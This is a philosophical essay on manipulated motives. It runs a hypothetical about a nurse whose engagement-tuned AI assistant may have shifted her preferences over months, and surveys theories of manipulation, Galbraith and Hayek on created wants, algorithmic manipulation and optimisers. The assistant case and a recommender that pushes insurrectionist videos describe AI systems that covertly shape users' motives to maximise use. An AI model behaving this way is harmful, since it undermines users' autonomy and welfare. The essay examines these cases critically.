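# Manipulated motives and trust in one's own reasons for action

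## Motives, reasons and upstream influence

People explain their actions by what they want and what they care about. They usually assume that they know what moves them and that these wants and cares are their own. Both assumptions have many doubters. Some psychologists hold that people often make up their reasons after the fact and sincerely believe them. Philosophers who write about free will imagine agents whose values someone else installed overnight. Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether advertising creates the wants that producers then satisfy.

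The topic of manipulated motives combines these doubts. Its central worry is upstream influence, which is influence on how a person's motives form rather than on her options or on a single choice. The worry is sharper when the influence comes from an external optimiser, meaning a person, organisation or system outside her that selects its influences by how well they bring about some result. Examples are a salesman who keeps whichever pitch sells and a conversational AI system that its makers keep adjusting towards longer use. If such an optimiser could change what a person wants without her noticing, that would threaten both her autonomy (governing herself by motives that are her own) and the trust she ordinarily places in her own reasons.

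In a hypothetical case, a nurse named Lena has talked every day for six months with an AI assistant whose makers tuned it to maximise conversation time. She now wants to give up her hospital job and work alone from home. Her reasons are good. Night shifts ruin her sleep, the ward never has enough staff, and telephone advice lines hire experienced nurses. She doesn't feel pushed. The wish feels like her own, and if anything like something she should have admitted to herself years ago. The assistant may or may not have influenced it, and Lena has no obvious way to find out.

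### What moves a person and what speaks for an action

A motive is a desire, value or concern that actually moves a person to act. The word also has a looser use. In a detective story, the gardener can have a motive for the murder even though the butler did it, which means only that the killing would have made sense for the gardener. Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, sets that use aside and requires a motive to have helped cause the action. He borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone signs a petition partly out of admiration for its promoter. The signer knows that admiration is no ground for signing, but is still sure that it was one of the strongest influences.

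Philosophers distinguish reasons from motives. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes to favour an action and acts on. A normative reason is a fact that does favour an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. His jealousy is a motive but not a motivating reason, because he is thinking about what he believes she has done, not about how jealous he is. Desdemona has in fact been faithful, so the normative reason he imagines does not exist, even if infidelity could favour murder.

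Motivating and normative reasons can also differ when the action is sensible. In another of the entry's examples, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She might even see both considerations and act on only one, so we cannot tell which reason someone acted on just by listing the good reasons they had.

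A value is a lasting concern that a person treats as important and uses to judge her passing wants. A second-order desire is a desire about her own desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, distinguishes merely wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that produces action. The stronger kind is close to endorsement, which means approving, on reflection, of being moved by a given motive. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving had no power over her does not endorse her motive.

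In these terms, the motive Lena reports is a wish for solitude. Her motivating reason is that night shifts ruin her sleep. She has a corresponding normative reason if the shifts do ruin her sleep and working from home would help. She also endorses the wish, which is probably a large part of what she means when she calls it hers.

### Accuracy, origin and merit

Lena's case raises three questions: whether the motive she reports is the one that moves her (accuracy), where that motive came from (origin), and whether it points to a good reason (merit). They are easy to confuse because Lena would probably answer all three with the same speech about sleep and staffing. But small changes to her story can change the answer to one question without changing the answers to the others.

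Suppose a supervisor has been bullying Lena for a year, and she is leaving to get away from him. She finds this humiliating, so she tells everyone, including herself, that she is leaving because she wants quiet. The assistant played no part. Her motive came from her own experience of the ward, and the bullying is an excellent reason to leave, but she is wrong about what her motive is.

Suppose instead that she wants to leave because she longs for quiet, as she says, and that leaving would do her good because the night shifts are damaging her health. But she developed this longing over six months in which the assistant said whatever kept her talking, including remarks that made company sound tiring. Her account of her motive is accurate and she has a good reason to leave, so the only problem is how the motive arose.

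A motive can be transparent and a person's own and still be a poor guide to action. In the last version of the example, Lena has never used the assistant. She has thought about solitude for years, wants it for no hidden motive, and describes the want correctly, but she is mistaken about what it would be like. Within months she is lonely and short of money, both of which she could have considered beforehand but didn't.

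People most often overlook the difference between whether a stated motive is accurate and where that motive came from. The psychologist Timothy Wilson imagined a customer in a fast-food restaurant who orders a chicken sandwich instead of her usual burger and explains that it tastes good and is a little healthier. She doesn't realize that encountering a very overweight person earlier that day made her think about weight and self-image. Hubacher Haerle argues that her explanation is still correct. The encounter caused her concern with health, and that concern caused the order, so she has identified a real cause but missed an earlier one. All explanations of actions are incomplete in this way, and he thinks it would be absurd to demand the whole causal history before granting that someone knows her motive. The sandwich case is a thought experiment and gives no evidence about how often people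 get their motives right, but the logical point doesn't depend on such evidence. If he is right, Lena could pass every test of self-knowledge without learning anything about whether the assistant shaped her.

A person's grounds for trusting her own motives support less than they seem to. Good arguments for a motive are evidence of its merit but little evidence of its origin, since a motive with a bad history can also have good arguments on its side, and an optimiser might succeed by supplying them. This difficulty remains even when the information is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that purely informational influence might still manipulate through the choice of which facts to present. The feeling that a motive is her own is evidence that she endorses it, but she could have come to endorse it in more than one way.

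Whether merit is independent of origin depends on what makes a fact a reason, and philosophers disagree about that. On value-based theories, a fact favours an action because the action would achieve something good, and changing what Lena wants does not in general change what is good. On desire-based theories, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because Ronnie wants to dance. Likewise, once Lena wants solitude, the emptiness of her flat becomes a reason to work there, so an optimiser that gave her the want would also have given her the reason. Under Bernard Williams's more demanding test, a person must be able to reach the decision by sound deliberation from the motivations she already has. That doesn't obviously help, because after six months Lena's motivations include the new one. The version of the story with a bad origin and good merit is therefore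 straightforward only if some reasons do not depend on what she wants, and her health may be one.

### Where an influence acts

Other people and systems could influence Lena's choices in several ways, most of them without changing her motives. The hospital could close her ward and offer her only remote work, which changes her options. A recruiter could tell her, falsely, that advice lines pay more than wards do, which changes her beliefs. A colleague could make her feel guilty enough to cover one Sunday shift, which changes a single choice, though by Monday she may care about the same things as before. Or the assistant could respond with special warmth whenever she describes an evening alone, day after day, until she prefers such evenings. This new preference will also affect later choices that nobody had in mind at the time.

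Changing people's beliefs is harder to separate from changing their motives than these examples suggest. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, discusses a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk. Rudinow held that the man deceives the travellers without manipulating them, because he exploits a goal they already have. On Rudinow's view, he would manipulate them if he used deception to change their goals or give them new ones. Todd replies with a variant in which the man falsely says that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, and the travellers decide to go to Minsk instead. The deception has changed their goal, but if they learned the truth they would probably feel duped rather than manipulated.

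Todd guesses that the trick is too crude, since it relies only on people's general readiness to believe strangers. Another difference seems at least as important in Lena's case. The travellers' new goal depends on one false belief, and correcting it will send them back towards Pinsk. If the assistant has changed what Lena enjoys and values, there may be no false belief to correct. She could read a full record of the six months, find every sentence in it true, and still want to leave.

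### Ordinary and global manipulation

A rough and disputed definition of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. Philosophers have applied the word to two very different things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls ordinary and global manipulation.

Ordinary manipulation is the kind people complain about in relatives, lovers and salesmen. In the entry's opening example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. So he charms her, nags her, makes her feel guilty, threatens to sulk, or undermines her confidence in her own judgment so that she will rely on his. He uses each tactic to influence a particular choice, and Tonya remains recognisably the same person.

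Global manipulation replaces most or all of what a person thinks and wants, usually by means that nobody has. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the standard examples. In one, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Sally goes to bed one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases whichever of her values conflict with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing, and implants his. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour, finds on reflection that it fits her values completely, and acts on it. Many readers judge Chuck responsible for his killings but not Sally for hers.

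Such stories are premises in an argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. According to the argument, the manipulated agent is not responsible, and nothing relevant separates her from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world, so ordinary agents in such a world are not responsible either. This purpose has little to do with persuasion, so philosophers who write these stories care little about how anyone might really manipulate an agent in this way.

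Few writers have tried to connect ordinary manipulation with global manipulation. The encyclopedia entry, revised in March 2026, names only two exceptions, Todd and Todd Long. A review of Coons and Weber's essay collection on manipulation in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also described the lack of an essay directly addressing the free will cases as an important omission, though it credited Long's essay with some interesting remarks on the responsibility of victims.

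Todd mostly emphasizes how different the two kinds are. Neuroscientists who control a man named Jones through a chip in his brain are certainly manipulating him. But it would be odd to call them manipulative people for doing so, just as it would be odd to call an engineer manipulative for working the controls of a machine, because they have no personal relationship with Jones to abuse.

Lena's case falls into the gap. The assistant uses ordinary means, such as talk, attention and a friendly tone, but they may have changed what she cares about rather than one decision. That is closer to the change in Sally, though much smaller. The psychologists left Sally's memory intact, so her new desire surprised her, and the surprise was a clue. Lena lacks that clue, because a preference that shifts a little each day for six months may never surprise anyone. Todd's remark about the engineer also applies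 with some force to an assistant that a company tunes using a numerical measure. One can ask whether it manipulates Lena without first deciding whether it has a manipulative character, or any character.

### Galbraith's demons

The suspicion that some businesses depend on creating other people's wants is much older than conversational AI. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash, an image that writers on advertising often quote. Galbraith argues that if the demons simply came, there would be every reason to applaud the effort to find the man his shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder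 whether the answer lay in "more goods or fewer demons".

The image is part of Galbraith's argument against the usual case for economic growth, which is that people have urgent wants that more production would satisfy. If production also creates those wants, partly through emulation of neighbours and partly through advertising (about $110 billion worth in 1987, according to a later edition), then satisfying them cannot justify the production. Galbraith compares an economist who misses this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

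In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek replies that Galbraith's conclusion does not follow. Hayek argues that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn all their other wants from one another. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools set out to instil a taste for literature, but that does not make the taste worthless. Hayek accuses Galbraith of judging the merit of wants by their origin. The charge is fair against part of the chapter, because Galbraith does assert that wants cannot be urgent if someone must contrive them.

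He is still right on the narrower point that a producer cannot cite satisfying a want as proof of its own usefulness if it created that want. If Lena's assistant led her to prefer its company, the hours she spends with it are poor evidence that it serves her well.

Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because each producer's efforts compete with those of all the others and with many other influences. Even a consumer under pressure from only one producer, he argued, would still have the much more powerful example of the people around him. This claim describes the conditions of persuasion in 1961, when an advertiser addressed thousands of strangers at once with the same poster. Lena's assistant talks to her alone, every day, and can adjust to each reply.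 She also now plans to leave the colleagues whose example might influence her in the other direction.

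## When shaping a motive is manipulation

Even if the assistant caused Lena's wish for solitude, it may not have manipulated her. Parents, friends and novelists give people new motives all the time, and most of them do nothing objectionable. Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from harmless influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, has defended a trickery account.

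Four cases show where the definitions disagree:

- A cinema flashes a message on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting cola. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.
- A mother reminds her grown son of everything she gave up for him until he feels guilty enough to come home for Christmas. Both of them know exactly what she is doing.
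- In an example from Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, a medical researcher tells dying patients that a new drug has serious side effects but extends life for twice as long as their present one. Both statements are true. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one.
- A music teacher plays records to a ten-year-old pupil and lets him see how much she enjoys them. By spring he loves music too, without having heard a single argument for it.

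### Influence that escapes notice

Eric Cave made the idea of bypassing reason precise in *What's Wrong with Motive Manipulation?* (2007). He distinguishes concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from "non-concern motives", which are unconscious. In motive manipulation, one person engages a non-concern motive in another, without force, threat or fraud, and so gets her to behave differently from how she would have behaved, given her circumstances and her initial ranking of concerns. In Cave's example, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play stirs up his companion's buried compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the play.

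Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way, and as a general definition it would be too narrow. It would exclude the researcher, who works on his patients' conscious desire to live longer. It would also miss some upstream influence. If the assistant changed Lena's ranking of concerns by engaging other things she consciously cares about, it did not manipulate her in Cave's sense.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) drop the restriction to unconscious motives. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers both the cinema and the researcher, since patients can't easily notice a missing number. The guilt trip is the worst counterexample because it is hard not to notice one. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*,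 Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open influence is really either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. This reply doesn't fit the mother well, since she offers hardly any argument and her son could refuse without suffering much.

Others have suggested that the manipulator hides only the intention. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. But a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative while hiding nothing. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention, but nagging doesn't seem to meet even that requirement.

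The hidden-influence account of manipulation may also cover the music teacher. A ten-year-old probably doesn't realise how much of his new taste comes from admiring her, and he couldn't easily find out. He does know that she is trying to interest him in music, but Lena also knew that she was talking to an assistant, and perhaps that its makers wanted her to keep talking. She still didn't know how the conversations were affecting her. The account therefore needs to specify how much of an influence a person must notice before it stops being hidden, because nearly every case of slow change in motive depends on the answer.

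### Reasons and mistakes

Gorin argues that manipulation need not deceive or harm anyone, or bypass anyone's rational capacities. In one of his cases, someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months. To earn his victim's trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check. If she later read about the plan in his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her from the first good argument.

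Gorin's later definition (2018), quoted in the encyclopedia entry, is that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The draft contrasts this with honest persuasion. An honest persuader who realises halfway through that his argument is unsound will normally stop, even if his listener is happily going along with it. A manipulator carries on, because he chose the argument for its effect. Good reasons may support what he wants his listener to do, but only by luck. Even a doctor who frames the survival figures so that her patient will choose the best treatment falls partly under the definition. She aims at what the patient has reason to do, but she picks the framing only because it works.

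On this account, the guilt trip is manipulation if the mother uses guilt simply because it gets results. Playing records is not manipulation if the music teacher does it because listening is how anyone discovers what is good in music. A man who dresses up for a job interview is a harder case, because he knows that one day's clothes tell the employer almost nothing about what he will be like at work. The encyclopedia entry uses such cases against the broad idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation, but they are also a problem for Gorin. He could reply that failing to track reasons is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, since his draft firmly commits him only to the claim that it is necessary. He would then need a further condition to distinguish the interview suit from the guilt trip.

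Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility lets Renzo answer an obvious counterexample. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She does what she has most reason to do, so the friend seems not to have made her fall short, but Renzo can say that she did it for the wrong reason.

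Renzo also holds that manipulation uses the target's rational faculties and doesn't bypass them. On this view, oddly, the cinema message seems not to manipulate people if it makes them go to the counter without deliberating, though it may if it makes them thirsty and they then weigh that thirst against the price and the queue.

The encyclopedia entry's main objection to accounts of this type is that "reason" has too many meanings (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and so on), and nobody can evaluate the accounts until their defenders choose one. The choice matters in Lena's case because, on a desire-based theory, she responds to her reasons perfectly well when she resigns. Any interference must then have happened earlier, while the desire was forming, and it is unclear which reasons she was failing to respond to at that point.

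Noggle's 1996 account compares manipulation to lying and holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true and relevant to the situation, a desire should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to what matters. In Werner's precise formulation, A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R. The account uses A's standard because reasonable people disagree about when anger or shame is appropriate, and because whether someone is lying also depends on what he believes.

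On Noggle's account, sincere people can't manipulate. A mother who sincerely thinks her son should feel terrible does not manipulate him by making him feel that way. Noggle accepted such results. He denied that a racist acts manipulatively in stirring up fears he considers appropriate, or that children do so by sulking when they really believe they are entitled to more attention. Werner's examples involve worse people. A racist school principal uses a condescending voice to frighten a student and stop her thinking clearly, because he believes that fear and submission are her proper condition. A man named Egon thinks the ideal state for anyone else is whatever best serves him. He can flatter and deceive people for his own benefit all his life without, on this account, ever manipulating anyone. I find it hard to see how a defender could make that acceptable, and Werner suspects that even Noggle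 might hesitate over Egon.

Jason Hanna and others avoid this by using an objective standard, on which manipulation means introducing attitudes that really are faulty. But then somebody has to decide which ones are faulty. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller ran into this difficulty with a book on manipulative marketing. Sarah Skwire objected that they saw manipulation wherever poorer people made choices they themselves would not have made. Someone who thinks no sensible nurse leaves a hospital job could make the same mistake about Lena.

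Nagging and peer pressure raise a separate problem, since they often work without giving anyone a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025 is meant to include them. It treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, one made against one's own better judgement. The son who thinks he should spend Christmas at home with his children, and gives in anyway, makes this second kind of mistake. Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works through akrasia, and everyday cases give him some support. For example, a father who buys the phone to end a month of nagging may have correctly judged that the peace is worth the money.

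### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), describe a patient whose physician has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, and refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. He takes it to avoid the awkwardness and keep a good relationship with his doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation, which they place between rational persuasion and coercion.

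On this view, the guilt trip is a central example, but the cinema and the researcher are counterexamples, because neither puts anyone under pressure. The usual reply is that pressure was meant to be only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition accordingly has two parts, deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Definitions with an "or" fit the examples better than their rivals, but they don't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

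Pressure also explains single choices better than it explains motives. The son who is pressured into coming home for Christmas does so without wanting to. After enough years he might want to come, but something besides pressure, such as habit or a wish to think well of himself, would probably have helped change his motive.

### Indifference and resemblance

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the manipulator does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. He borrows Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. Her arguments may be excellent, but she would have used slander if it had worked better. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness, but he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan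 with great care.

On this view, whether the music teacher manipulates the boy depends more on her purpose than on her method. She does not manipulate him if she chooses a record so that he can hear what is worth loving in it. Playing him the same record would be manipulation if the school paid her by the number of pupils who signed up for lessons and she used whatever brought them in.

The definition still faces the objection that it includes too much. Much harmless influence, such as wearing a suit to an interview, has nothing to do with revealing reasons, and Klenk concedes that avoiding classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly remains a key challenge. He suggests comparing the method someone used with the one she would have chosen if she had aimed to reveal reasons. That test would narrow the definition, but it would also clear the politician of manipulation, since a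 sincere candidate would have chosen rational arguments too. Klenk therefore seems to need either a different test or a different view of the politician.

Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept instead of seeking necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Its instances resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees, and he thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unifies them. The features that make the metaphor apt include intending to influence people in this way, getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, causing effects she doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation.

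No single case can refute such a view, so critics have to object to its consequences. Cohen counts it as manipulation when people use small non-rational means to calm a nervous guest or smooth over an awkward moment, and he accepts that manipulation is therefore not even typically bad. Noggle replies in the encyclopedia entry that people who call an influence manipulation usually mean partly to condemn it. For practical purposes, Anne Barnhill suggests sidestepping the dispute by identifying the feature that provoked the charge and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

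### The four cases compared

The table applies each definition to the four cases. Most of the verdicts follow from the definitions but do not appear in the sources.

| Account | Cinema message | Open guilt trip | Selective truths | Music teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive manipulation | Yes | Only if it engages an unconscious motive | No | Only if it engages an unconscious motive |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
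| Failure to track reasons | Yes | Yes, if she uses guilt because it works | Yes | No, if she wants him to hear what is good in music |
| Interference with responding to reasons | Only if it works through deliberation | Yes, if he goes for the wrong reason | Yes | No |
| Leading astray (Noggle 1996) | Yes, unless the advertiser thinks the desire ideal | Only if she thinks the guilt excessive | Yes | No |
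| Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or he gives in against his judgement | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes, unless she means to show him a real debt | Yes | No, if she chooses the music to reveal its worth |
| Cluster | Clear case | Partial resemblance | Strong resemblance | Little resemblance |

The researcher counts as a manipulator on nearly every account except those based on pressure or unconscious motives. So under most definitions, someone can manipulate another person using only true statements. On most accounts, the music teacher is not a manipulator, although she changes her pupil's motives more deeply and permanently than anyone else in the four cases. Instilling a motive is therefore not enough for manipulation, even when it is done without argument.

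Many of the verdicts also depend on facts about the influencer that the person being influenced often can't observe, such as what the mother thinks her son deserves or why the teacher chose the record.

### Manipulation without intentions

Human manipulators don't always know that they are manipulating someone. Marcia Baron argues that for manipulation, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants and be reckless about the means, and that a manipulator may be unaware of this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, apparently to make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious intention of doing so. Joan has a mind that could hold an unconscious intention, but many people doubt that a recommender algorithm has intentions of any kind.

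*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some users keep watching because they like the videos, and others because they can't look away, even though they find them repulsive. The engineer foresaw none of this, so it is hard to say that he manipulated anyone.

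The essay drops the requirement that manipulation be intentional, which would imply that no manipulation took place here. But a simple version of this view would count too much as manipulation. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly has a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. The essay therefore adds a condition. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the feature or behaviour is there. The algorithm meets this condition because it shows the videos partly for their tendency to hold people's attention in this way, while the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger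 looks that way.

The encyclopedia entry lists these philosophers among those who think that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do, but their own position has been stronger. *Manipulative Machines* (2022), by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines, and the later essay maintains that algorithms really can manipulate people. Sven Nyholm more cautiously calls the influence of such systems "manipulation-like".

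Klenk reaches a similar result by treating purpose as function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking users in, and that function explains the design whether or not anyone at the company intended it. A recommender system likewise has the function of keeping people engaged, and revealing reasons to them doesn't help explain what it recommends. So on Klenk's definition it manipulates them, whatever its designers intended.

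Klenk and Pepp's group would agree that a system that exploits compulsive viewing is manipulative, but they would disagree about one that holds people's attention with good arguments. Suppose Lena's assistant learned that she keeps talking to it longest when it gives her careful, accurate reasons for leaving the ward. The assistant does not manipulate her on the 2024 essay's test, because such reasons engage her rational decision-making, but it does on Klenk's test, because it gives them in order to prolong the conversation. This disagreement is not marginal, since an optimiser that is free to use any means will use good reasons whenever they work best.

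Another option is to say that an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from dealing with users manipulatively. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it gives a strange result when a careful designer's system goes wrong anyway. Two users could receive the same messages with the same effects, and only the one whose system had a negligent designer would be a victim of manipulation.

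In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk argued that manipulative behaviour, such as a system's, and manipulated behaviour, such as its user's, need separate accounts. He proposed that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. Since technology can enable injustice, people can be manipulated by it even if no machine ever acts manipulatively. The proposal avoids the puzzle about machine intentions, but whether a user has been manipulated then depends on a theory of injustice, which is no less disputed than machine intentions.

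### What makes manipulation wrong

Allen Wood argues that wrongness should not be part of the meaning of "manipulation", as it is of "murder", because moral argument should point to facts that justify condemnation and not merely express it. Most philosophers agree with him, and few think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator could make a captured terrorist reveal the location of a bomb by playing on her emotions, hardly anyone would want him to refrain. Baron defends a more moderate view, that we should presume manipulation is wrong. The presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as when a footballer feints, and in others a great enough good can outweigh the wrong.

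Harm explains why manipulation is wrong in many cases, but not in all. Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and an infection and won't go to hospital. She sometimes mistakes her son for her dead husband, whose advice she would follow. Her son waits for such a moment, pretends to be his father, and asks her to go. His manipulation benefits her, and he may have been right to do it. But if harm were the only thing wrong with manipulation, there would be no objection at all to well-meant manipulation like his, and few philosophers accept that.

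The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a broader argument from welfare in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025). People are likely to know most about their own lives, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who probably lack critical information. This argument works well for the researcher's patients. It is harder to apply to a changed motive, because Lena still makes her own choice and knows more than any outsider about what she wants, even though the assistant may have replaced that want.

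Many writers say manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy, although Sarah Buss and others dispute that it does. A related but distinct explanation comes from Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Renzo develops the idea by arguing that the manipulator takes over the target's practical agency and turns it against itself. The medical researcher's plan works only because his patients can infer that twice as long is a great deal longer, and he uses that ability to fill his trial.

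Well-meant manipulation is a difficulty for Renzo, because a friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abusive partner is serving her ends. Renzo replies that the friend still imposes an end of his own, that she achieve her ends, and doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue them. The reply is plausible, but it relies on her freedom to choose, so his explanation again comes close to the appeal to autonomy.

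Noggle's newer account gives a simpler answer, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics doubt that this explains why people often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, while an ordinary mistake would only annoy them.

Sophie Gibert (2023) defends a "Reductive View", on which wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. She supports this partly by citing legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where manipulative tactics can seem acceptable. In the unpublished manuscript *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) replies that the morality of such tactics is disputed, so intuitions about them prove little. He thinks the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that it isn't wrong even when other things are equal,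 because no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. That conclusion depends partly on his broad definition of manipulation, which includes calming a nervous guest with kind words.

On Gibert's view, Lena has a complaint only if the assistant infringed a right she has independently of any theory of manipulation. A lie about the pay on advice lines might infringe a right not to be deceived. Six months of warm and truthful conversation would be harder to object to, unless people also have a right against interference with their minds, which is the subject of Thomas Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026). Gibert could appeal to that right only if there were reasons to accept it besides wanting to explain why manipulation is wrong.

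## What makes an outside cause an optimiser

Every motive has outside causes. The assistant may have contributed to Lena's wish to work alone, but so did her parents, the noise on the ward and perhaps a wet autumn. If an outside cause were enough to make a motive suspect, every motive would be suspect, and the suspicion wouldn't help tell one motive from another. So any special worry about the assistant has to rest on some feature that the weather lacks.

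Suppose a thunderstorm keeps Lena at home one Saturday. She cancels dinner with friends, enjoys the quiet, and begins to think about a quieter life. The storm has changed her mood and may have given her a new motive. But if a friend with a car had rung the doorbell, she would have gone to dinner, and the storm would have continued unchanged.

Now suppose her cousin Marek wants her to leave the ward and go into business with him. He praises working from home. When she shrugs, he brings up her sleep. When she says she sleeps well enough, he invites her to lunch with a former nurse who is delighted to have left. On any one evening Marek may affect her less than the storm did. Over a year, though, she is much less likely to escape his influence by luck, because when one approach fails he tries another.

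James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), drew the same contrast between iron filings and Romeo. When a card separates the filings from a magnet, they press against the card and stay there, but Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. Romeo has a fixed end and will change his path as often as he needs to reach it, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents.

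An outside cause is an optimiser, in the sense that matters here, if it tries different influences, keeps the ones that bring a particular result closer, and compensates when the target resists. It doesn't need a mind to do this. A program that sends out ten versions of an email and then keeps using whichever one people open most has the first two features. If it tries new versions when people stop opening that one, it also has the third.

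### Targets and disturbances

Optimising systems have no agreed formal definition, though *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on the theory of agents, says people tend to think they know one when they see it. In 2020 Alex Flint, who writes on AI safety, offered a useful definition: a system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, which he calls the basin of attraction. The system keeps moving towards the target set even if disturbed on the way.

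One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program will still arrive at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed this way. Another example is a team of builders with a blueprint. If a vandal knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

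The definition is broad enough to include a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but a fence would stop it, whereas a robot charged with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. So the useful question about an influence on Lena is how many kinds of disturbance it could overcome.

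Flint also describes whole systems, without first dividing them into a part that optimises and a part that it works on. He thinks no such division makes sense for a tree. But the idea of an external optimiser requires one. There has to be something outside Lena, such as Marek or the assistant together with the company that tunes it, whose removal would remove the tendency. If Lena would talk herself into leaving from almost any starting point, even without anyone or anything else influencing her, then the optimising system is mostly Lena.

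Another property in Flint's account, retargetability, separates platforms from weather especially well. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target without making it less persistent. Nobody can redirect a thunderstorm this way, but the makers of Lena's assistant could train it to increase hours of sleep instead of minutes of conversation. Much the same machinery would then push her in another direction, just as persistently.

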